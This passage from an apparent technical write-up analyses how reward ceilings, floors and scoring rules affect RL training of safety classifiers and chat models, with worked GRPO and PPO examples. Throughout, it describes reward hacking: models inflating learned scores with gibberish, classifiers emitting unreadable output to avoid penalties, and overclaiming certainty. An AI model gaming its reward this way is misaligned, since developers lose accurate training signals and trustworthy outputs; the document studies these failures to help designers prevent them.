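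| Raw score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 10.00 |
| Fixed maximum | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Running clipping | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Min-max rescaling | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Running clipping did worst of the four forms in Fu and colleagues' experiments, although it looks best on this single group. It is the only form that gives the exploit no more reward here than a good explanation.

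### Bounded rewards in chat models

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on preferred responses from a dataset of about 33,000 comparisons. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons. It picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs, leaving many errors to exploit. They then trained the chat model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO that uses a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward.

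Without a bound, the reward kept rising while the responses got worse. Fu and colleagues found replies that were stuffed with words the reward model scored highly, were far too long, or stayed on topic but ignored the question. In one case, a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, and the model answered with a nearly meaningless mixture of technical and poetic phrases.

Fu and colleagues first tried fixed maximums, including one of 5, and followed the runs for two passes through the data. Lower ceilings reduced the reward hacking. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model had a similar effect, lowering the reward model's score while raising the share of responses that a judge preferred. They presented the capped runs as training curves and did not include a fixed maximum in their benchmark comparison.

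For that comparison, they trained a model with each form for one pass through the data. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge, here the language model DeepSeek-V3, compares two models' responses to a set of instructions. They compared each trained model with the starting model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. The win rates below are corrected for response length because judges tend to favour long answers. MT-Bench scores responses from 0 to 10.

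| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% | 4.6 | 899 |
| Unshaped | 0.10% | 1.9 | 2,008 |
| Running clipping | 0.00% | 1.3 | 3,096 |
| Min-max rescaling | 66.98% | 4.9 | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.81% | 5.1 | 1,207 |

The gap between 0.10% and 70.81% exaggerates what a developer would gain, because it compares models at the end of a fixed amount of training, when the unshaped run had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right time. With the sigmoid, the reward curve also levelled off while the win rate was still high, which gave the developer a signal to stop.

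Most of the evidence comes from automated judges. To check their reliability, two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of responses from a later experiment with the sigmoid. One preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%.

All these experiments trained chat models, not classifiers. The chat models' whole reward came from a reward model, whereas a program can check a classifier's verdict against a label. The results are therefore most relevant to classifier rewards that include a learned score, such as one for the quality of an explanation, and provide little evidence about rewards for the verdict itself.

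### Why some bounds fail

A likely reason running clipping fails is that its ceiling rises as more outputs use the exploit. In the example above, honest explanations average 0.4 and the ceiling starts at 0.6. Suppose the program calculates the running mean and standard deviation from the raw scores. Once a tenth of recent outputs use the exploit and the rest score 0.4, the mean is 1.36, the standard deviation is 2.88 and the ceiling is 4.24. When half of them use it, the ceiling is 10.0 and no longer reduces the exploit's reward.

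Min-max rescaling also uses running figures, but its output always stays between 0 and 1. A new record score makes all later rewards smaller instead of raising the ceiling. This probably also helped by giving more weight to the penalty PPO subtracted for drifting from the starting model, since that penalty did not shrink with the rewards.

But min-max rescaling still rewards equal gains in the raw score equally, however high the score already is, so an increase from 8 to 9 adds as much reward as an increase from 0 to 1. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass through the data, the win rate with min-max rescaling fell, while the win rate with the sigmoid stayed high.

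Very high scores were also the least reliable. Fu and colleagues compared the preference probability, which the sigmoid calculates, with the win rate measured using DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the probability reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality. Because the sigmoid cannot exceed 1, raising the score past that point adds at most about 0.2 to the reward.

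The curve's position matters as well as its limits. Fu and colleagues tested a steeper sigmoid with the same floor and ceiling as PAR, but shifted three points to the right. It was almost flat at the starting model's level and steepest three points above the reference score. The model learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. Sigmoids that ignored the reference score also did worse than those centred on it. One reference response per prompt was enough to correct this.

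They also tested an earlier method that takes the logarithm of a centred sigmoid, which has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. It scored 47.56% on AlpacaEval, slightly below the starting model. It used a higher reference score than PAR, so it is hard to attribute its difference from PAR to the missing floor.

### Why the effect was smaller under GRPO

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between unshaped rewards and the sigmoid using four base models and several training methods. Under PPO, three of the four models hacked the unshaped reward. Gemma2-9B did worst, with its win rate falling to zero, but it remained stable with the sigmoid.

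Under GRPO, the sigmoid made less difference. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with the sigmoid, so the sigmoid reduced the hacking without stopping it. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with the unshaped reward, at about 84% compared with 81%. Neither Gemma2 model collapsed with either reward.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the critic. It learns by reducing the square of its prediction error, so a few huge rewards produce huge errors and unstable updates, and its bad predictions then distort the training of the chat model. GRPO has no critic to destabilise. They support this account with a proof that rewards smaller than 1 in size keep the variance of the total reward below

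1 / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount on later rewards. At the γ of 0.999 that they used, this limit is a million, so the proof alone explains little. The better evidence is that the critic's loss was visibly steadier with the sigmoid.

Another likely reason is that GRPO, as Fu and colleagues ran it, already limits the effect of an extreme reward by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

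### What a ceiling does to GRPO's advantages

The four explanations from the earlier table can serve as a GRPO group. Their raw rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 10 have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 4.16, so the exploit's advantage is

(10 − 2.8) / 4.16 = 1.73

With a ceiling of 1, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The exploit's advantage is then

(1 − 0.55) / 0.30 = 1.52

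This calculation uses the unrounded standard deviation of 0.296. The ceiling removes 90% of the exploit's reward but only 12% of its advantage. If the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, it falls from 7.2 to 0.45, a sixteenth of its original size.

The division has this effect because the ceiling also shrinks the standard deviation, σ. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on planning vehicle paths, points out that dividing by σ amounts to weighting each group by 1/σ. In this example, the ceiling raises that weight from 0.24 to 3.4, which offsets most of the reduction in the exploit's lead.

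*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that even without a ceiling, no advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1) after dividing by the group's standard deviation. For four rollouts the limit is 1.73, which the exploit has already reached to two decimal places, so raising its reward from 10 to 10 million would barely increase its advantage. With only two rollouts, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the advantages depend only on the sign of the reward difference. The better rollout gets +1 and the other gets −1, so a ceiling matters only if it makes the two rewards equal.

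Some designers limit the advantage instead of the reward. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, uses groups of eight and clips normalised advantages to between −3 and 3. The largest possible normalised advantage in a group of eight is √7, about 2.65, so the clipping can never have any effect.

A ceiling can still be useful with normalised GRPO because of its effect on the honest rollouts. The table gives the advantages of the good explanation and the exploit under each form, with and without the division.

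| Form | Good, divided by σ | Exploit, divided by σ | Good, undivided | Exploit, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −0.53 | +1.73 | −2.20 | +7.20 |
| Fixed maximum of 1 | +0.17 | +1.52 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Running clipping | +0.90 | +0.90 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Min-max rescaling | −0.53 | +1.73 | −0.22 | +0.72 |
| Sigmoid | −0.34 | +1.71 | −0.08 | +0.37 |

With raw scores, training makes the good explanation less likely, because the exploit raises the group's mean far above that explanation's score. The three honest explanations also get nearly the same normalised advantages, between −0.63 and −0.53. A ceiling of 1 widens that range to between −1.18 and +0.17, so training again favours the good explanation over the weak one. Training still reinforces the exploit most in either version of GRPO.

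Min-max rescaling leaves the normalised advantages exactly as they were. This is true of any linear rescaling, r′ = a × r + b with a above 0, if it applies equally to the whole group. Subtracting the mean removes b, and the division cancels a, just as it cancels a class weight:

A′ = (a × r + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ = A

Min-max rescaling would therefore have practically no effect under normalised GRPO, so it cannot be expected to repeat its 66.98% there. Fu and colleagues tested it only with PPO. A bound changes normalised advantages only if it clips the rewards, as a fixed maximum does, or transforms them nonlinearly, as a sigmoid does. Here, all three honest scores lie close to the reference, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so it barely changes their relative spacing.

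A designer who wants the ceiling to reduce the size of the update can leave out the division. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and describes it as recent practice, though its rewards are only 0 or 1. Leaving out the division affects every group, because groups with larger differences in reward then have more influence on training. The designer therefore has to make sure that the sizes of the rewards reflect what matters.

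### Where to put the ceiling

A ceiling of 1 lowers the exploit's reward but leaves it above the best honest explanation's 0.6. Only a ceiling of 0.6 or less would remove that lead, and the two would then get the same reward, so training would reinforce both equally. No ceiling can push the exploit's reward below the honest explanation's, because it caps high scores without distinguishing genuine ones from false ones.

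With a lower ceiling of 0.3, the fair and good explanations would get the same reward as the exploit, so training would no longer favor good explanations over fair ones. If every explanation in the group reached the ceiling, training would not update the classifier at all. A reasonable starting ceiling is the highest score that the reward model gives to explanations that people have checked and found good. The ceiling should then stay fixed, or at least not follow the scores of the model being trained.

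When a reward has several parts, the designer also has to choose which part to cap. Suppose the classifier earns 1 for the right verdict plus the score of its explanation. If the designer caps the total at 1.5, a wrong verdict could earn 1.5 by using the exploit to inflate its explanation score, while a right verdict with a weak explanation might earn 1.2. If the designer instead caps the explanation score at 0.5, the right verdict still earns 1.2 but the wrong one earns only 0.5.

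## Setting a floor on the reward

A reward floor limits the penalty for any one mistake. Suppose a designer considers a missed harmful item ten times as bad as a false alarm and sets the penalties at 10 points and 1 point. A floor of −3 would cut the penalty for a miss to 3 points and leave the penalty for a false alarm unchanged. This makes training steadier, but it also changes which items the classifier learns to flag.

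### Why designers limit penalties

For example, a GRPO group might contain eight rollouts for one harmful item. Four flag it under the right category and get a reward of 1, three flag it under the wrong category and get 0.5, and one calls it harmless. The table shows the advantages when the penalty for that miss is 1 point and when it is 100.

| | Right category | Wrong category | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
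| Penalty of 1, undivided | +0.44 | −0.06 | −1.56 |
| Penalty of 100, undivided | +12.81 | +12.31 | −88.19 |
| Penalty of 1, divided by σ | +0.69 | −0.10 | −2.46 |
| Penalty of 100, divided by σ | +0.38 | +0.37 | −2.65 |

Training makes the wrong category less likely with the small penalty, but with the large one it reinforces the wrong category almost as strongly as the right one, because the −100 pulls the group's average reward far below both. If the designer leaves out the division by σ, the group's advantages also become about 50 times as large in total. In a batch of eight prompts, this one miss would probably outweigh the other seven groups combined, and most of the update would go toward making flags more likely.

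Some scores have no lowest value at all, such as the logarithmic score for stated probabilities, and need a floor for that reason alone.

### How a floor moves the flagging threshold

Suppose an item is harmful with probability p, a miss costs M points, a false alarm costs F, and correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the item costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it costs p × M. Flagging therefore pays when

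p > F / (F + M)

With M = 10 and F = 1, the threshold is 9%. A floor of −3 raises it to 25%, and a floor of −1 raises it to 50%, the same as with a plain reward for matching the label.

To see how much worse this makes the classifier, take 1,000 items. The classifier correctly estimates a 2% chance of harm for 850 of them, 15% for 100 and 40% for 50, so 52 are harmful on average. The table shows what a classifier would do if it maximised its reward. The last column totals its errors using the designer's weights of 10 points for each miss and 1 for each false alarm.

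| Penalty for a miss in training | Flagging threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0 | 948 | 948 |
| 10 | 9% | 17 | 115 | 285 |
| 3 | 25% | 32 | 30 | 350 |
| 1 | 50% | 52 | 0 | 520 |

The best policy is to flag everything when the penalty is 100 and nothing when it is 1. Labelling errors make large penalties even riskier. If annotators wrongly mark 2% of ordinary small talk as harmful, a penalty of 100 makes it worthwhile to flag all small talk. With a penalty of 10, this happens only if the error rate exceeds 9%.

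The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, so a designer can add a floor without moving the threshold by shrinking both penalties in proportion. Penalties of 3 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm stay within a floor of −3 and keep the threshold at 9%. But other parts of the reward then count for more, so a bonus of 0.5 for a good explanation, for example, would outweigh the penalty for a false alarm.

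If the reward depends only on the verdict, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels these penalties, just as it cancels a class weight. Harmful and harmless items that look alike to the classifier then have equal influence, and the threshold returns to 50%. To avoid this, a designer can apply the weights after the division, leave the division out, or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Khosravi and colleagues do.

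### Unequal penalties in trained classifiers

Khosravi and colleagues added a penalty for missed harm to their prescription classifier's reward after recall fell in an early run. They set all the weights by hand and used the same ones for all twelve models:

| Part of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict | +0.5 |
| Flags, if the case tests one decisive risk | +1.5 for that flag, up to +0.5 for F1 over the others |
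| Flags, in all other cases | up to +1.5 for F1 |
| Complete set of 17 flags | +0.2 |
| Right verdict and decisive flag in one of the model's weak categories | +0.3 |
| Unsafe prescription called safe | −1.0 |
| Each false flag | −0.3 |
| Verdict that contradicts the flags | −0.3 |
| Excessive length | up to −0.1 |

A wrong verdict also reduces the credit for flags to a quarter. The reward has no explicit floor, but it cannot fall much below −6, because there are only 17 categories to flag falsely. A miss carries the largest single penalty, though four false flags together reduce the reward more.

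Correct answers earn large rewards here, so the flagging threshold depends on the whole gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. On a safe prescription, the right answer earns 2.2 and a false alarm with one flag earns −0.1, a gap of 2.3. On a prescription with one decisive risk, the right answer earns 2.7, ignoring the weak-category bonus, and a miss earns about −0.7, a gap of 3.4. Flagging therefore has the higher expected reward when the probability of a decisive risk is above roughly 40%. The penalty for a miss lowers this threshold only modestly, from about 49%.

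Those figures assume that the model names the right risk. If it names the wrong one, a correct "unsafe" verdict gets a reward of only 0.4, and flagging has the higher expected reward only when that verdict is more than 68% likely to be correct. The reward thus discourages a model from reporting a danger it cannot identify.

The next table converts the published rates for five of the models into counts, using the test set's 379 unsafe and 350 safe prescriptions. The last column shows how GRPO changed the weighted error total when a miss counts as ten false alarms, so a negative number is an improvement.

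| Model | Unsafe prescriptions caught | False alarms | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 373 → 362 | 86 → 45 | +69 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 361 → 373 | 54 → 140 | −34 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 365 → 373 | 59 → 99 | −40 |
| MedGemma-4B | 371 → 372 | 91 → 57 | −44 |
| WildGuard-7B | 330 → 374 | 13 → 45 | −408 |

Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 91.5%, while ShieldGemma-2B's fell from 90.1% to 79.9%. If a missed unsafe prescription counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the order reverses. But just over half of the test prescriptions are unsafe, which favors a model that flags many prescriptions. If only 5% were unsafe, ShieldGemma-2B would raise about 150 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe prescription it caught.

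It is unclear how much of this is due to the penalty for misses, because Khosravi and colleagues did not test it separately. They did test another feature, reference guidance. When all eight answers to a prescription earned the same reward and it was below the maximum, they replaced one with a reference answer that earned the maximum, so the group could produce an update. This affected only about 5% of groups, but without it Qwen3-4B's recall fell from 95.5% to 93.1%, and its false positive rate rose from 12.9% to 19.7%.

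Penalties can also vary with the kind of mistake. Li and colleagues do this in Hi-Guard, their moderation system that filters posts with a small model and classifies the rest with a larger one. They arrange the categories in a four-level tree, so a post might belong under minors, then inappropriate behaviour, then delinquent social settings, then underage drinking. Each correct level scores 1. Choosing another category under the same parent subtracts 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the level, and the levels below the mistake score 0. The reward is the average over the four levels, plus 1 for a valid format.

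| Answer | Average over levels | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Sibling error at level 1 or 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sibling error at level 3 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sibling error at level 4 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Safe post called risky, or the reverse | −1.25 | −0.25 |

Li and colleagues penalised errors at the deepest level most heavily because sibling categories there are easy to confuse. They also gave confusion between safe and risky the lowest accuracy score in the scheme. As a result, a risky post flagged under a neighbouring behaviour earns no more reward than a risky post that the classifier misses. When the first three levels are clear but two behaviours at the fourth are equally likely, choosing one of them has a higher expected reward than answering "no risk" only if the chance of harm is above 67%.

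The scheme also contains a shortcut, because naming the wrong top-level category always earns 0.75, while a classifier choosing among three equally likely behaviours has an expected reward of only 0.50. Li and colleagues report that their model mostly confused neighbouring categories, so it does not seem to have learned this shortcut.

Replacing a right-or-wrong reward with graded penalties raised average recall from 77.8% to 80.5% on risky categories seen in training and from 53.1% to 59.4% on new ones. Precision fell by 1.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. Five professional moderators compared the explanations that three versions of the model gave for 170 correctly classified posts. They rated the explanation from the version with graded penalties best in 73.3% of cases, against 11.3% for the same system without them.

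### Outputs with no usable verdict

A classifier that writes its verdict as text sometimes fails to produce one. It may run out of tokens, repeat itself or break the required format, but the training program still has to give the output a reward. If that reward is higher than the reward for a wrong answer, the classifier can earn more by producing unreadable output when its answer is likely to be wrong.

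Suppose the reward is 0 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and −0.5 for an unreadable one. If a classifier is right with probability p, its expected reward for a readable answer is −3 × (1 − p), which is higher than the reward for an unreadable one only when p is above 83%. In a group with five right answers, two wrong ones and one unreadable one, the mean reward is −0.81, so the unreadable answer has an advantage of +0.31 and training reinforces it. Dividing by the standard deviation only reduces the advantage to +0.25.

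In general, answering pays when

p > (unreadable − wrong) / (right − wrong)

where each word stands for the reward of that outcome. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in GSPR, the policy-reading classifier, by multiplying the whole reward by the format score. An unreadable output then earns 0, the same as a completely wrong answer, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. Hi-Guard also gives 0 to an unreadable output, but there a wrong answer can earn less than that.

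A fixed penalty is the other common choice. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train AI agents that call software tools, rather than to train classifiers. A program checks each completed run against a list of safety and helpfulness criteria and gives it a score between −1 and 1. A run that does not finish within the token limit gets −0.5, because its incomplete record cannot be scored reliably. The program also subtracts 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, since an agent might otherwise drop its reasoning to satisfy the safety criteria more easily.

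| Reward | Right | Wrong | Unreadable or unfinished | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hi-Guard, safe or risky | 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 11% |
| RUBAS, all criteria met or none | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| Worked case | 0 | −3 | −0.5 | 83% |

When a classifier chooses between two verdicts with equal penalties, it can always be at least 50% sure of one of them, so only the worked case makes an unreadable output attractive. Lower thresholds can matter when the classifier chooses among many categories.

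Unequal penalties widen the gap that a cheap unreadable output leaves. If a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and an unreadable output 0.5, being unreadable is the best choice whenever the chance of harm is between 5% and 50%. Those are the items on which a verdict would be most useful. The shortcut disappears once an unreadable output costs at least

F × M / (F + M)

which is the expected cost of the best verdict on the hardest possible item. Here that is 0.91, so charging the same as for a false alarm is enough. In the worked case, where both kinds of error cost 3, the figure is 1.5.

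GSPR also gives 0 to outputs that mix languages or repeat themselves, but removing the incentive does not always remove the behaviour. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that checked only the verdict, 31.6% of its responses mixed English and Chinese. With the full GSPR reward, which also includes credit for the category, 15.6% did. The rate fell to 0.04% only when they first fine-tuned the model on examples in the right format. One possible reason the mixing persisted is that a zero does not lower the model's reward on items it would have got wrong anyway.

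The evidence from RUBAS is also mixed. An agent that expects to meet less than a quarter of the criteria would earn more by never finishing, but the trained agents did not end up doing this. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score over four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the score on a test of ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. Loye and colleagues also trained agents with a simpler reward of 1 for a safe run, −1 for an unsafe one and −0.5 for an unfinished one. In all three attempts on GLM-4.7-Flash, this reward produced agents that repeated text or stopped calling tools. A different reward that gave unfinished runs 0 failed in the same way, so the −0.5 probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

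A designer can also avoid setting a price by leaving unreadable outputs out of the update, as in the training of RH-Detect.

### The case for a very large possible loss

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) argue in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent will be wary of untried strategies if it believes that a very large loss is possible. This seems to be a reason to remove the floor.

Suppose a familiar strategy earns 0.9. The agent estimates that an untried strategy has a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of earning the worst possible reward. If the worst reward is 0, the untried strategy earns 0.99 on average, so the agent switches to it. If the worst reward is −100, the average is −0.01, so the agent keeps the familiar one.

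In this design, true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward as low as −L is possible. Long experience of good rewards makes the agent confident that familiar behaviour is safe, but gives it little evidence about strategies it has never tried. When its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor, a trusted person or AI system. It also hands over control at random times, less often as time goes on, so that it can learn from what the mentors do.

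The results rest on strong assumptions:

- The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of possible environments, and the true environment is one of them.
- The true rewards never fall below 0.
- The agent can find the best plan under its beliefs, which is impossible to compute exactly for the very general beliefs that Ebtekar and Cohen have in mind.
- A mentor is always available. For the safety result to be useful, the mentors must also behave safely, although they do not need to recognise every possible catastrophe.

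The first theorem, on capability, shows that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it falls short by more than a given margin grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, but the theorem also includes constants that can be large. A larger imagined loss L weakens the guarantee because several of these constants contain (L + 1)², which becomes about 84 times as large when L rises from 10 to 100.

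Learning from mentors also takes a long time. The theorem's schedule makes random handovers rarer but longer over time. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps.

The second theorem is a safety guarantee. If a short computer program could recognise an event from the record of what has happened, the agent's own plan never causes that event before a mentor has caused it. So if the mentors never cause such a disaster, the agent's own plan will not cause it either. The guarantee does not cover harm that takes a long program to describe.

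The central mechanism does not carry over to a classifier trained with GRPO, which learns only from the rewards its rollouts receive. If the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 for an exploit that no rollout tries, every group's mean and standard deviation stay the same, and the penalty has no effect. Once a rollout incurs the penalty, the penalty dominates the update, as the penalty of 100 did above. The argument is therefore not a reason to remove the floor from a classifier's training reward. The true rewards in Ebtekar and Cohen's design also have a floor, set at 0.

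The mentors are easier to transfer to a classifier. A designer can let the classifier pass an item to a human reviewer for a fixed penalty. If the penalties are 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, passing the item on is the best choice when the chance of harm is between 5% and 50%. An unreadable output with a small penalty was the best choice in the same range, but now a person examines the doubtful items. Raising the review penalty to 0.8 would narrow the range to between 8% and 20%, which a team with few reviewers might prefer.

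## Rewarding the classifier's stated probability

A classifier can pass doubtful items to a reviewer only if it can estimate how doubtful they are. A verdict of "harmless" alone does not distinguish a 1% chance of harm from a 40% chance. A probability also lets a developer change the flagging threshold after training, so customers who weigh misses and false alarms differently can use the same classifier.

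### Scores that leave no room for a threshold

Deployed classifiers often have to keep their false positive rate below 1%. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B to label text safe or unsafe and used the probability of the verdict token as its score. When the model reasoned before its verdict, it caught 76.9% of harmful items at the default threshold, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate was at most 1% cut the share caught to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the model caught 40.0% at that limit.

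The reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so mistakes looked as certain as correct verdicts. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, measured the same effect in a guard model for text and images. In that model, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. Liu and colleagues also found polarised scores at Meta.

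A usable probability should also be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the items a classifier rates at 30% should be harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, items are sorted into bins by stated probability. The ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean probability and its actual share of harmful items, weighted by the number of items in the bin. A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. For example, one that answers 50% every time has an ECE of 0 on a set where half the items are harmful.

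Developers can repair some miscalibration after training. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as moderators and found them all overconfident. Fitting one number per model, a "temperature" that pulls every probability towards 50%, cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But a temperature doesn't change the order of the items, so it cannot separate items that all have a score of 1.

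### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

Reasoning can polarise scores without any reinforcement learning, as it did in Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned model. A right-or-wrong reward adds a second push in the same direction. Suppose that 80% of the items that look like this one are harmful, and the classifier answers "harmful" with probability p. Its expected reward is

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

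which is highest at p = 1. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among fixed options, makes this argument and concludes that such a reward trains the answer and not the probability. If the classifier instead writes its probability as a number and the reward checks only the verdict, the number has no effect on the reward at all.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward, then tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, and asked for its confidence. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and its ECE and its Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that claimed complete certainty about every answer would get the same two scores.

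### The Brier reward

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets its highest expected score by stating its true belief. Let y be 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, let p be the stated probability of harm, and let b be the classifier's actual belief. The Brier reward is

R = 1 − (p − y)²

A harmful item then earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a harmless one earns 1 − p². The classifier expects these outcomes with probabilities b and 1 − b, so its expected reward is

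b × (1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − b) × (1 − p²) = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = b. Misstating the belief by 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.04 on average, whether p is too high or too low. Because p and y both lie between 0 and 1, their squared difference does too, so the reward has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 without clipping.

Bounds alone do not make a reward proper. Replacing the squared difference between p and y with the absolute difference keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but a classifier whose actual estimate is 0.8 would average 0.80 by reporting 1 and only 0.68 by reporting 0.8.

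An extra floor also spoils the Brier reward. If no output can earn less than f, where f is at most 0.5, a classifier whose belief is between 1 − f and 1 gets a higher expected reward by claiming certainty than by stating its belief. A floor of 0.2 affects beliefs above 80% and, by symmetry, below 20%. A floor of 0.5 favors claiming certainty for every belief except 50%, which brings back the fault of the right-or-wrong reward.

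The Brier reward barely penalizes a classifier for understating the risk when harm is rare. A classifier that states 0.1% for an item with a 2% chance of harm loses, on average, less than 0.0004 in reward compared with stating 2%. GRPO estimates advantages from a handful of rollouts, so noise probably hides a difference that small. A team that wants to send everything above 1% to a reviewer would need the classifier to tell 0.1% from 2%.

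### What a floor does to the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score gives far more weight to such differences. It pays log p if the item is harmful and log(1 − p) if it is harmless, using natural logarithms. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which used this score to train language models to state their confidence, proves that it is proper. The expected score is

b × log p + (1 − b) × log(1 − p)

and its slope is b/p − (1 − b)/(1 − p). The slope is zero only at p = b, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum. In the example of an item with a 2% chance of harm, stating 0.1% now costs 0.041 on average, over 100 times as much as under the Brier reward.

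The score has a ceiling of 0 but no lower limit. If an item turns out to be harmful, a classifier that gave a 1% probability of harm earns −4.6, one that gave 0.01% earns −9.2, and one that gave 0 earns minus infinity. The designer has to limit the penalty, and the obvious way is to set a floor.

Suppose the floor is −2 and the belief is 0.8. Stating 0.8 earns

0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50

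while stating 1 earns

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.40

Without the floor, a false claim of certainty would cost infinitely much. With it, the claim costs 2 when it is wrong and nothing when it is right. Overclaiming pays from a belief of about 0.7 upwards, and underclaiming pays from about 0.3 downwards. A lower floor shrinks these ranges but never closes them:

| Floor | Stating 1 pays when the belief is above | Stating 0 pays when the belief is below |
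|---|---|---|
| −2 | 69% | 31% |
| −3 | 87% | 13% |
| −5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| −10 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

For a floor of −L, each range is roughly e^(1−L) wide, which is small for a large L but always above zero. The ranges matter more for a safety classifier than their widths alone would indicate, because most of the items it sees are probably harmless. With a floor of −2, the classifier does best by stating 0 for every item below 31%, so a developer could no longer set a threshold at 9%. A floor of −10 avoids this problem, but one confident mistake can then dominate an update, as large penalties did for plain verdicts.

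Limiting the probability works better than limiting the reward. The training program can limit the stated probability to a fixed range, such as 0.135 to 0.865, before taking the logarithm. The lowest possible reward is again −2, but a correct claim of certainty now earns −0.15 instead of 0. The next table gives the expected reward for three answers when the belief is 0.8.

| Reward | State 0.5 | State 0.8 | State 1 |
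|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.50 | 0.68 | **0.80** |
| Brier | 0.75 | **0.84** | 0.80 |
| Brier, floor of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | **0.90** |
| Logarithmic | −0.69 | **−0.50** | −∞ |
| Logarithmic, floor of −2 | −0.69 | −0.50 | **−0.40** |
| Logarithmic, limited probability | −0.69 | **−0.50** | −0.52 |

*Rewarding Doubt* limits its score in this way with a small constant, and acknowledges a drawback. All stated probabilities beyond the limit earn the same reward, so the model cannot learn to distinguish between them. Within the limit, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual confidence.

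### Training with a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule can still produce extreme answers if GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three rollouts for one item give probabilities of harm of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each rollout receives the Brier reward, and 80% of similar items are harmful. The table shows each rollout's average advantage over many such items.

| Stated probability | Undivided | Divided by σ |
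|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 0.8 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 0.9 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

The division makes training favour 0.9 instead of 0.8, the true figure. The three rewards are spread four times as widely when the item is harmless as when it is harmful, so the division shrinks the penalty for overclaiming much more than the gain from it. Once the answers move to 0.9, the same bias pushes them even higher.

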